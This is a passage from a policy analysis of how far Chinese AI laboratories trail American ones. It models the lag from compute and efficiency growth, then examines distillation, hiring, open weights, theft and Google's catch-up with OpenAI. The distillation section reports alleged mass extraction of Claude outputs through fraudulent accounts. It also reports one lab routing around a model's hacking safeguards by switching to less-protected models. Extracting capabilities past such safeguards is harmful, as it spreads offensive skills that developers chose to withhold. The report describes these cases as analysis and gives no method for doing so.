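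Set the leader's compute and efficiency to 1 at the start. After t years its effective compute is e^((c + a)t). The follower has a k-th of the compute and uses the methods the leader had d years earlier, so its effective compute is e^(ct + a(t − d)) / k. The lag L is how far back one must go to find the leader at that same level:

e^((c + a)(t − L)) = e^(ct + a(t − d)) / k

Taking logarithms and cancelling the terms in t gives

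L = (ln k + a·d) / (c + a).

American spending of $800 billion and Chinese spending of $139 billion give a ratio of k = 5.75. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. At that rate, if the follower learns new methods without delay, the lag is ln 5.75 / ln 12, or 0.70 years, which is about 8 months. A half-year delay raises it to 11 months. The delay adds less than three months because the follower's compute keeps growing while it waits for the new methods.

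The follower can also put a larger share of its compute into its largest training run. If its share is twice the leader's, the gap for that run falls to 2.9 and the lag to about 5 months with no delay.

The lag grows with the logarithm of k, so very large gaps produce fairly modest lags. At these growth rates, each doubling of k adds 3.3 months, and even a hundredfold gap would mean a lag of less than two years.

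### Published growth rates

Recent estimates of both growth rates are mostly higher than these round numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. Using either end of Epoch AI's range, fourfold or sixfold, changes the lag by less than a month.

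Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Some researchers pick a level of capability and track the least training compute needed to reach it. Others fit an equation that links capability, compute and release date. Both methods are less reliable because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates threefold growth a year. It starts from the price of running a model to a given score, which has fallen five- to tenfold a year, then restricts the data to open models to remove the effects of competition and adjusts for cheaper hardware. *A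 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, but its range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate is meant to include the training that follows the base model, which earlier estimates don't fully capture. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

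With compute growing fivefold a year and k still at 5.75, these estimates give the following lags.

| Efficiency growth per year | Source | No delay | Half-year delay | No delay, follower's share doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 8 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 5 months | 9 months | 3 months |
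| 60-fold | MIRI | 4 months | 8 months | 2 months |

Sixfold seems a reasonable middle value, so the calculations below use it with fivefold growth in compute. MIRI's figure is less suitable because it measures how efficiently developers can reproduce old capabilities, and the leader may not be able to advance the frontier at the same speed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year in total, which is slower than in any row of the table and would give a lag of nine months with no delay.

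With a half-year delay, the lag is about the same whichever estimate is right, because faster progress in methods makes a gap in compute matter less but each month of delay matter more.

### Old capabilities get cheaper while the frontier moves on

The formula implies that the follower keeps catching up with the leader's past without ever catching the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both can happen together. They split the path from money to performance into two steps. An investment of i dollars buys some number of operations, f_h(i), and the developer's algorithms turn those operations into performance:

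p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both steps become more efficient over time. This produces an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Greater efficiency also produces a performance effect, in which the same money buys better performance, and this helps the leader as well.

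Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X.

A follower that never raised its budget would show the same pattern. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, so the follower's effective compute would still rise ninefold a year. Starting 5.75 times behind, it would reach the leader's present level in just under ten months. But the leader's effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, so by then the leader would have about fifteen times as much as the follower.

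The leader's advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress there hardly matters, and followers can catch up completely. Many uses of AI in factories and offices may reach a similar ceiling. But in direct competition, a small advantage can matter a lot. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples, and the same is probably true of cyberattack and defence.

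The basic account assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues drop both assumptions, and each change favours the leader. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4. Leading laboratories also stopped publishing details of their methods. But a developer that releases its model's weights gives others the capability without the training cost.

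### Does spending stand in for compute?

Capital spending is a fairly good proxy for compute at the national level. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute within its borders as China, and using that ratio instead of the spending ratio would lengthen the estimated lag only from about six months to seven. The gap in usable compute may be larger, because the software for Chinese chips is less mature.

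The bigger problem is that laboratories, not countries, train models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-equipped American laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest of the American total includes a lot of compute that has little to do with developing frontier models.

The gap between laboratories may well be larger than the gap between the countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips in December 2025. A Chinese laboratory with 5.75 times less computing power would have had the equivalent of about 300,000, or 11% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for the whole country. ByteDance could have had that many, but Moonshot and Z.ai almost certainly did not. Anthropic spent over ten times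 as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories have ten to a hundred times the compute of Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Under the formula, those ratios would give lags of 8 to 16 months with no delay. Using national spending in the formula therefore probably understates the lag for most Chinese laboratories.

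### Putting more compute into one run

A follower can make up some of this difference by concentrating its compute. China as a whole has more compute than OpenAI, so in principle it could attempt a training run as large as OpenAI's. This would be difficult because China's chips are of many types and are spread across many companies and locations, and many are already being used to serve customers.

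A single company has an easier way to concentrate its spending. Before the final training run, developers spend heavily on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release. A follower that already knows what worked for the leader might skip many of the experiments and spend more on the final run.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested this with the stock market filings of two Chinese start-ups. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with an estimated 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which would support the doubling in the table, but a large part of MiniMax's training was for a video generator. Excluding that training lowers the share to about 12%, which is probably too low because Denain and Wu could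 not also exclude the video generator's experiments from the total.

Doubling the share looks possible but optimistic. If Z.ai's share is more typical, concentration shortens the lag by only about one month, from just over six months to just over five. The evidence is thin either way because it covers only three companies and none of China's largest. It also combines all of a company's final runs, and a company could put an unusually large part of that compute into one flagship model.

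### If China's compute grows more slowly

With equal growth rates, the lag stays constant. If the follower's compute grows at a lower rate, c_F, the gap in compute widens every year and the formula becomes

L(t) = (ln k + a·d + (c − c_F)·t) / (c + a).

The lag then grows by (c − c_F)/(c + a) years each year. Epoch AI found, in data up to January 2025, that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from elsewhere. If those rates continued from today's spending ratio, with no delay in learning methods, the lag would grow by almost two months a year.

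| Years from now | Gap in compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.75 times | 6 months |
| 1 | 9.5 times | 8 months |
| 2 | 16 times | 10 months |
| 3 | 26 times | 12 months |

The measured lag has not clearly lengthened like this. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap had not changed much, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Chinese spending has also been erratic. Rhodium Group estimated that it grew 33% in 2025 and forecast that it would double in 2026.

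The next few years could look more like the table if Huawei falls further behind Nvidia because it lacks foreign memory chips, as Epoch AI thinks it could, and if the November rule cuts off much of the overseas renting.

The lag would also lengthen if growth slowed on both sides. Training runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year forever, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Part of the growth has come from longer runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year in both countries, the lag would settle at about eight months instead of six, because the ratio between the two sides would stay the same but the follower would take longer to grow by that ratio.

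### Does capability depend on effective compute?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits an equation to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The equation separates the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, each developer's own advantage, and whatever is peculiar to a single model. Compute accounted for about 80–90% of the best models' performance, but only 32% of the differences among all 809 models.

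The figure for the best models may be too high. In this sample, the compute used to train the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold between late 2022 and early 2025, while growth of fivefold a year would have produced only about a 56-fold rise. The sample seems to lack some of the largest early models, which would make scale look more important than it was.

Compute efficiency also varies a lot between models from the same developer. Those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, a much bigger difference than the gap in spending between the two countries. Epoch AI's speculative estimates suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less than a seventh of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4, yet GPT-5 scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula can therefore help estimate the average lag over many models, but it is of little use for any one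 release.

Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10^15 training operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many. A laboratory with less compute gets a smaller benefit from this kind of method, even if it learns of the method on the same day.

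In the extreme case, all measured efficiency growth would come from using a few existing methods at larger scale. The follower could then get those gains only by adding compute, and with no delay the lag would be ln 5.75 / ln 5 years, or 13 months. The actual case is probably much less extreme, because better training data has also contributed a great deal. The experiments were also tiny by current standards, so applying their results to frontier models is a large extrapolation.

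### Experiments and users

The formula treats all of a laboratory's compute as going into its best model, but most of it goes elsewhere. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of released models. Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to mid-2025, about a twenty-third as much. A laboratory with far more compute for experiments can test more ideas, and test them at a scale where the results are reliable. It should therefore find more new methods first, and it may increasingly use its compute to automate some of the research. Followers have to copy the methods they lack the compute to discover, so a gap in compute can also cause part of the delay d.

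Serving users takes about as much compute as research and development. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two, serving about a billion users. More users bring in more money for the next training run. Models that reason at length need more compute for each answer, so a laboratory short of compute has to limit the reasoning, raise its prices or turn customers away.

A follower with fewer users can use a larger share of its compute for training. Releasing open weights has the same effect, because other companies then serve some of the users. But the lost revenue may leave the developer with less to spend on its next model.

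### Comparison with the measured lags

With the middle growth rates and no delay, the formula gives a lag of about six months. Epoch AI puts the long-run average at seven months, and this year's Chinese flagships seem to have been about two to six months behind at release. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because reasonable inputs give anything from two months to more than a year. Errors could also cancel out. For example, national spending probably understates the gap between laboratories, while leaving out distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) overstates the disadvantage of being behind.

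The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones, so a formula that gives a lag of six months fits the public results but not the private ones.

The formula is more informative when run backwards, to calculate the gap in effective compute that each lag implies. At the middle growth rates, a seven-month lag implies a sevenfold gap and a five-month lag implies a fourfold gap. The 64-day lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro implies only a 1.8-fold gap.

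If that gap came from compute alone, Moonshot would have needed more than half as much compute as Anthropic. By estimates for the end of 2025, that would be almost a quarter of all the compute available to Chinese companies, which is very hard to believe of a start-up. Moonshot must have gained a lot from something other than its own compute, or the test made Kimi look better than it is. Both are probably true to some extent.

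Money and chips are not enough on their own. Amazon is one of the largest investors in AI data centres and has no trouble buying American chips, but by Raschka's measure its Ergo model was 175 days behind when the weights came out in December. That was nearly three times the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro a month earlier.

Changes in the lag would test the formula better than the size of the lag at one date, and the November rule may soon provide such a test. If the rule halved the compute available to the leading Chinese laboratories while American growth continued, the formula predicts that their lag would grow by about two and a half months. A much smaller change would suggest that Chinese laboratories depend less on their own compute than the formula assumes.

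## How followers learn what leaders know

Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier than expected given Moonshot's computing power, so the company probably learned a good deal from others. Followers can learn from papers, downloadable weights, new employees, news that something works, the answers of stronger models, and theft. Learning from a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, probably helps Chinese laboratories most, and it is the method American companies and officials have tried hardest to stop.

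### Papers and proof that something works

A rival can start testing a published method the day it appears, without first working through the ideas that failed. Google's transformer is the best-known example. But a paper doesn't supply chips or data, and it leaves out many small engineering decisions. The leading American laboratories also publish much less than they used to.

Chinese laboratories still publish a lot and learn from each other's publications. DeepSeek described its "sparse attention" in September 2025. The method reduces the computation needed to process long texts because each new token draws on only the most relevant earlier tokens. Less than five months later, Z.ai used it in GLM-5, according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

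Even if a leader publishes no paper, its success shows that a goal is reachable, so followers can invest in it with less risk. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners ran soon after the first. In 2021, a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team knew only the outline of the design. Its program scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and may have needed about half the compute.

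Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI released o1 in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute behind o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess. Ideas can spread quickly, but a follower that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving.

### Hiring

People who change employers bring knowledge that papers rarely contain, such as which promising experiments failed. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to lead research on its models, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI the same year. New employees can save a laboratory months of wasted experiments, but they can't bring their old employer's chips, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

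Hiring probably helps the United States more than China. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

### How distillation works

In its original form, distillation trains a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training adjusts the student to reduce

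loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v),

summed over all tokens. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 8% of the time. The student learns the right answer and also which mistake is the most tempting.

Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it produces. In that case p is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all others, so the loss becomes −ln q(chosen token). Developers use the same loss to train a model on any other text. What American companies call distillation is therefore mostly ordinary training on text that a better model wrote. The follower collects tasks, has the stronger model answer them, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest.

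Training on a stronger model's outputs can save a lot of compute, especially for reasoning. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts. With reinforcement learning, its developer would need about a thousand attempts to get one success for the model to learn from. A stronger model might produce a worked solution on the first try.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by training several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The examples came to roughly 4 billion tokens, whereas a full training run uses trillions.

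| Model | Active parameters | AIME, competition mathematics | MATH, easier mathematics | GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

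The students came close to their teacher, R1, on the easier mathematics, but the small ones did much worse on harder problems. None of them beat R1 on any of the three tests.

Developers also distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission. Anthropic, for instance, does not allow customers in China.

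### The accusations

American complaints go back to at least 2024. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models that year. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

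American laboratories began to publish large figures for suspected copying of their models in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek and others were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Mahmood's testimony to that committee. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, Lawfare reported.

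In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
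| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The periods differ, so daily averages are easier to compare than totals. Alibaba's total overlaps with the 28.8 million exchanges in the June accusation, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

Epoch AI, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, assumed about 10,000 tokens per exchange when it estimated how much data MiniMax had collected. At that length, Alibaba's exchanges would total about 1.5 trillion tokens. That is 4% of the data Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max, and almost 400 times as much as DeepSeek needed for its Qwen experiment.

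Not every exchange produced training data. Z.ai used many of them to clean up and grade data it already had, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal software. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of those answers for training.

The US government has repeated and extended these claims. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, addressed the subject in a White House memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, he said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September three American security agencies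 accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024 and said the Chinese government probably knew.

### China's reply

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond publicly when Anthropic first accused them. Alibaba did not answer a Chinese state newspaper's questions in June. The same newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused in September.

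In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations of distillation baseless. It said they applied a double standard, since American companies also distil from Chinese models, and argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

This last argument works fairly well against Kratsios's claim about Fable. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so it could have influenced only the last stage of training. Anthropic's September report also says Moonshot mainly used the older Opus models. But the argument doesn't work for Opus 4.6, which had been available for about five months.

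Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for tighter controls on them. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of a campaign that began in July but gave no hard evidence of the link. That campaign also started too late to have contributed much to Kimi K3.

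Still, Anthropic's account is detailed, and OpenAI and three government agencies describe similar activity, so Chinese laboratories very probably collected American models' answers on a large scale. It is much less certain how much this improved any particular Chinese model.

### Restrictions and their first effects

American laboratories have made distillation harder. Anthropic bans accounts that it links to Chinese laboratories, can require suspicious users to prove their identity, and shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Semafor reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about attempts to distil their models.

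The US government has mostly made threats so far. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions within weeks. China warned of countermeasures in September, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026) summarises Lambert's fear that broad laws would mainly hurt Western academics and small companies, because the Chinese laboratories would carry on anyway.

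Some evidence suggests that the technical defences work. One of The Business Times's sources said they contributed to the delay to GLM-5.5. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Fable because of the model's safeguards. But Z.ai then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it thought were less well protected. So one company's defences are of limited use if a rival with a similar model has weaker ones. Chinese laboratories can also buy recorded conversations from resellers, which is harder for American companies to detect.

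### How much distillation is worth

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. It concluded that distillation probably reduces the compute they need severalfold, but not tenfold.

The evidence on how much distillation saves is patchy. In the R1 experiment, it seemed to save several times the compute on GPQA-Diamond and a hundred times or more on MATH, but gains on single tests may not carry over to other work. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another clue is that people preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, although the small model did quite a bit worse on some tests.

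A saving of this size can shorten the lag by months. At the middle growth rate used earlier, a thirtyfold increase in effective compute each year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind. If distillation tripled its effective compute, the lag would fall to about four months. By the same calculation, if distillation now doubles or triples a follower's effective compute, blocking it completely would add about two to four months to the lag.

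ByteDance offers a rough comparison with Moonshot. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot but had no clear lead over it for most of 2026. Distillation could be one reason, though the two companies differ in many other ways.

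Distillation doesn't give a follower the chips to train a large model. Lawfare reported that DeepSeek V4 was late because the company had tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the frontier. A follower also usually has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

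A student model may also fail to learn skills that its teacher refuses to demonstrate. The Decoder suggested this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and Moonshot would have collected few answers to them. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's research found that a model can gain dangerous abilities from distilled reasoning about other subjects.

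### Can a distilled model overtake its teacher?

Distillation needs an existing, stronger model to learn from, so the method by itself generally only lets a laboratory follow. A laboratory that uses distillation may still be able to lead, though people often conclude that China can only follow.

A student model can learn from several teachers with different strengths. Its developer can also ask a teacher the same question many times and keep only the best answers, so that the student trains on answers better than the teacher's average. The student can then improve further through its own reinforcement learning. A laboratory that saves compute by distilling can use more of it for original research.

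Chinese laboratories have done original work that other developers find useful. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about earlier text, so long conversations need less memory. This especially helps companies short of high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek also developed group relative policy optimisation, which reduces the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average, so developers don't need a second model to estimate how good each answer should be.

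Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes MuonClip, a method that keeps large training runs stable. MuonClip builds on Muon, which Keller Jordan and other researchers had published the previous year. When Z.ai's larger GLM-5.5 was delayed, the company redesigned an existing model of 750 billion parameters to make GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

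The hacking tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggest that Chinese laboratories can do more than copy. AISI found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, yet Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5. Moonshot may have learned from other strong models, but it apparently matched Mythos 5 without distilling it.

A laboratory that matches the leaders' models four to five months later is still following them, however. Epoch AI points out that the biggest advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute for experiments. To overtake them, a Chinese laboratory would probably need a similarly important discovery and enough compute to exploit it before the leaders copied it.

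### What American companies learn from China

Knowledge also flows from China to the United States, mostly through open weights. When a developer releases a model's weights, others can have the finished model within hours, but they don't get the training data or the skill to make the next one. They can also see every probability the model calculates, which allows distillation in its original form, where another model is trained to match those probabilities. The developer can't block this.

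Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Most American AI start-ups seem to use Chinese weights somewhere, and some Western laboratories train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones. Sequoia's example is Inkling, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines. Sequoia invests in technology companies and may have its own interests here, but other evidence fits the pattern. China's Ministry of Commerce noted in July that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

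The leading American laboratories gain less, because their own models are already stronger, but they can still use Chinese methods. OpenAI may have done this when it reportedly used a looped design after ByteDance researchers had published one. A good method can help the leader more than it helps its inventor, because the leader can apply it with more compute.

### Why some Chinese laboratories are closing their models

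Releasing open models helped Chinese companies become known abroad and brought them free help. Outside developers test and improve open models, the technology executive Alvin Graylin told DW. The main drawback is lost revenue, since other cloud companies can sell the same model for less. As a company becomes better known and needs more money for training, keeping its best model closed makes more sense.

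Since mid-2024, Alibaba has released most of its models openly but kept its best ones closed. Baidu moved in the other direction. It had defended closed models, but opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

If more flagship models are closed, knowledge will probably spread more slowly within China. A start-up that can't download Alibaba's best model has to use a weaker one or do more of the training itself. American start-ups would face the same choice. But rivals could still pay for access to a closed model and distil from it, as Chinese companies have allegedly done with Claude. Laboratories can also publish their methods without releasing weights. Closing models would therefore slow the spread of models more than the spread of ideas. It might also give the strongest Chinese laboratory more revenue for its next model and leave the others further behind.

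### Theft

Stolen trade secrets save a follower research time, much as a new employee's knowledge does, while stolen weights would give it a finished model at once.

The clearest public case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom an American jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centre systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government.

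Neither case is known to have produced a competitive Chinese model. Stolen weights are also unlikely to explain the best Chinese models, because anyone can download and inspect many of them, and American companies would probably recognise a copy of their own model. A thief could hide stolen weights by keeping them private and using them only to train another model, but Chinese models would then probably trail American ones by less than the months that most tests show.

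Stolen trade secrets could have helped more without leaving such visible traces. Under the earlier formula, learning every new method a month sooner shortens the lag by only about half a month. Even if theft saved two or three months on every important method, which seems unlikely, it would shorten the lag by little more than a month. This estimate is very uncertain, because successful thefts may never become public. Theft could matter much more in the future if someone stole the weights of a powerful model that its developer had not yet released. The thief could then match the leader's best model immediately, until the leader finished the next one.

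## How Google fell behind OpenAI and caught up

People who doubt that a lead in AI can last often point to Google. OpenAI publicly overtook Google when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and three years later Google had the best model. Google took about 11 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4. It first topped a broad ranking between 20 months and three years after ChatGPT's launch, depending on the ranking. It has since lost the lead more than once, and in November 2026 its best model was third.

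### Google before ChatGPT

Until late 2022, most people in the field considered Google the world leader in AI research, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. Earlier language models read a text one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which makes it practical to train on thousands of chips. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later. Google had also bought the London laboratory DeepMind for roughly $500 million in 2014, and it made its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

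Google even had a chatbot, LaMDA, which it demonstrated in May 2021 and described in a paper in January 2022. The largest version had 137 billion parameters and could consult a search tool before it answered. Google's researchers found that a bigger model gave better answers, but size alone did much less for safety and factual accuracy.

This was one reason to hold LaMDA back. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT appeared, and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later. Google also had more to lose than a start-up. False answers could damage trust in its search engine, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on the advertisements that bring in most of the company's revenue. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then the head of AI research, told staff in December 2022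 that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small company.

Google lost people as well as time by being cautious. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper, left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build.

### Did Google trail in models or only in products?

In April 2022, Google published a paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 6,144 TPUs, using about eight times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3. Few people outside Google could use PaLM, but its test scores were public. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, and with the best results published by others. Many of those results came from PaLM or from models Google had built on it in 2022.

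| Test | GPT-3.5 | Best PaLM-based model in OpenAI's comparison | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 75.2% | 86.4% |
| ARC, school science | 85.2% | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande, common sense | 81.6% | 85.1% | 87.5% |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 64.1 | 70.8 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 57.1% | 58.8% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval, programming | 48.1% | 26.2% | 67.0% |

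Google's models matched or beat GPT-3.5 on five of the six tests but were far behind on the sixth, programming. The comparison slightly favors Google because it uses the best of several Google models. None of the tests measures how well a model holds a conversation, which OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to do. Still, Google's problem when ChatGPT launched seems to have been mostly that it had failed to release a product.

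But that is only true of the models people knew about. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by around August 2022, so it already had a much better model in private when ChatGPT came out. Google had probably been behind for months without knowing it. The gap became public on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. It beat the PaLM-based models by 11 points on MMLU and by 33 on school mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about eight times as much compute as Google had used for PaLM.

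### The code red, Bard and the merger

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch, according to Quartz. In December 2022, Google declared a "code red", an internal emergency, and managers moved staff from other projects to work on a response. Pichai feared for the future of the search business.

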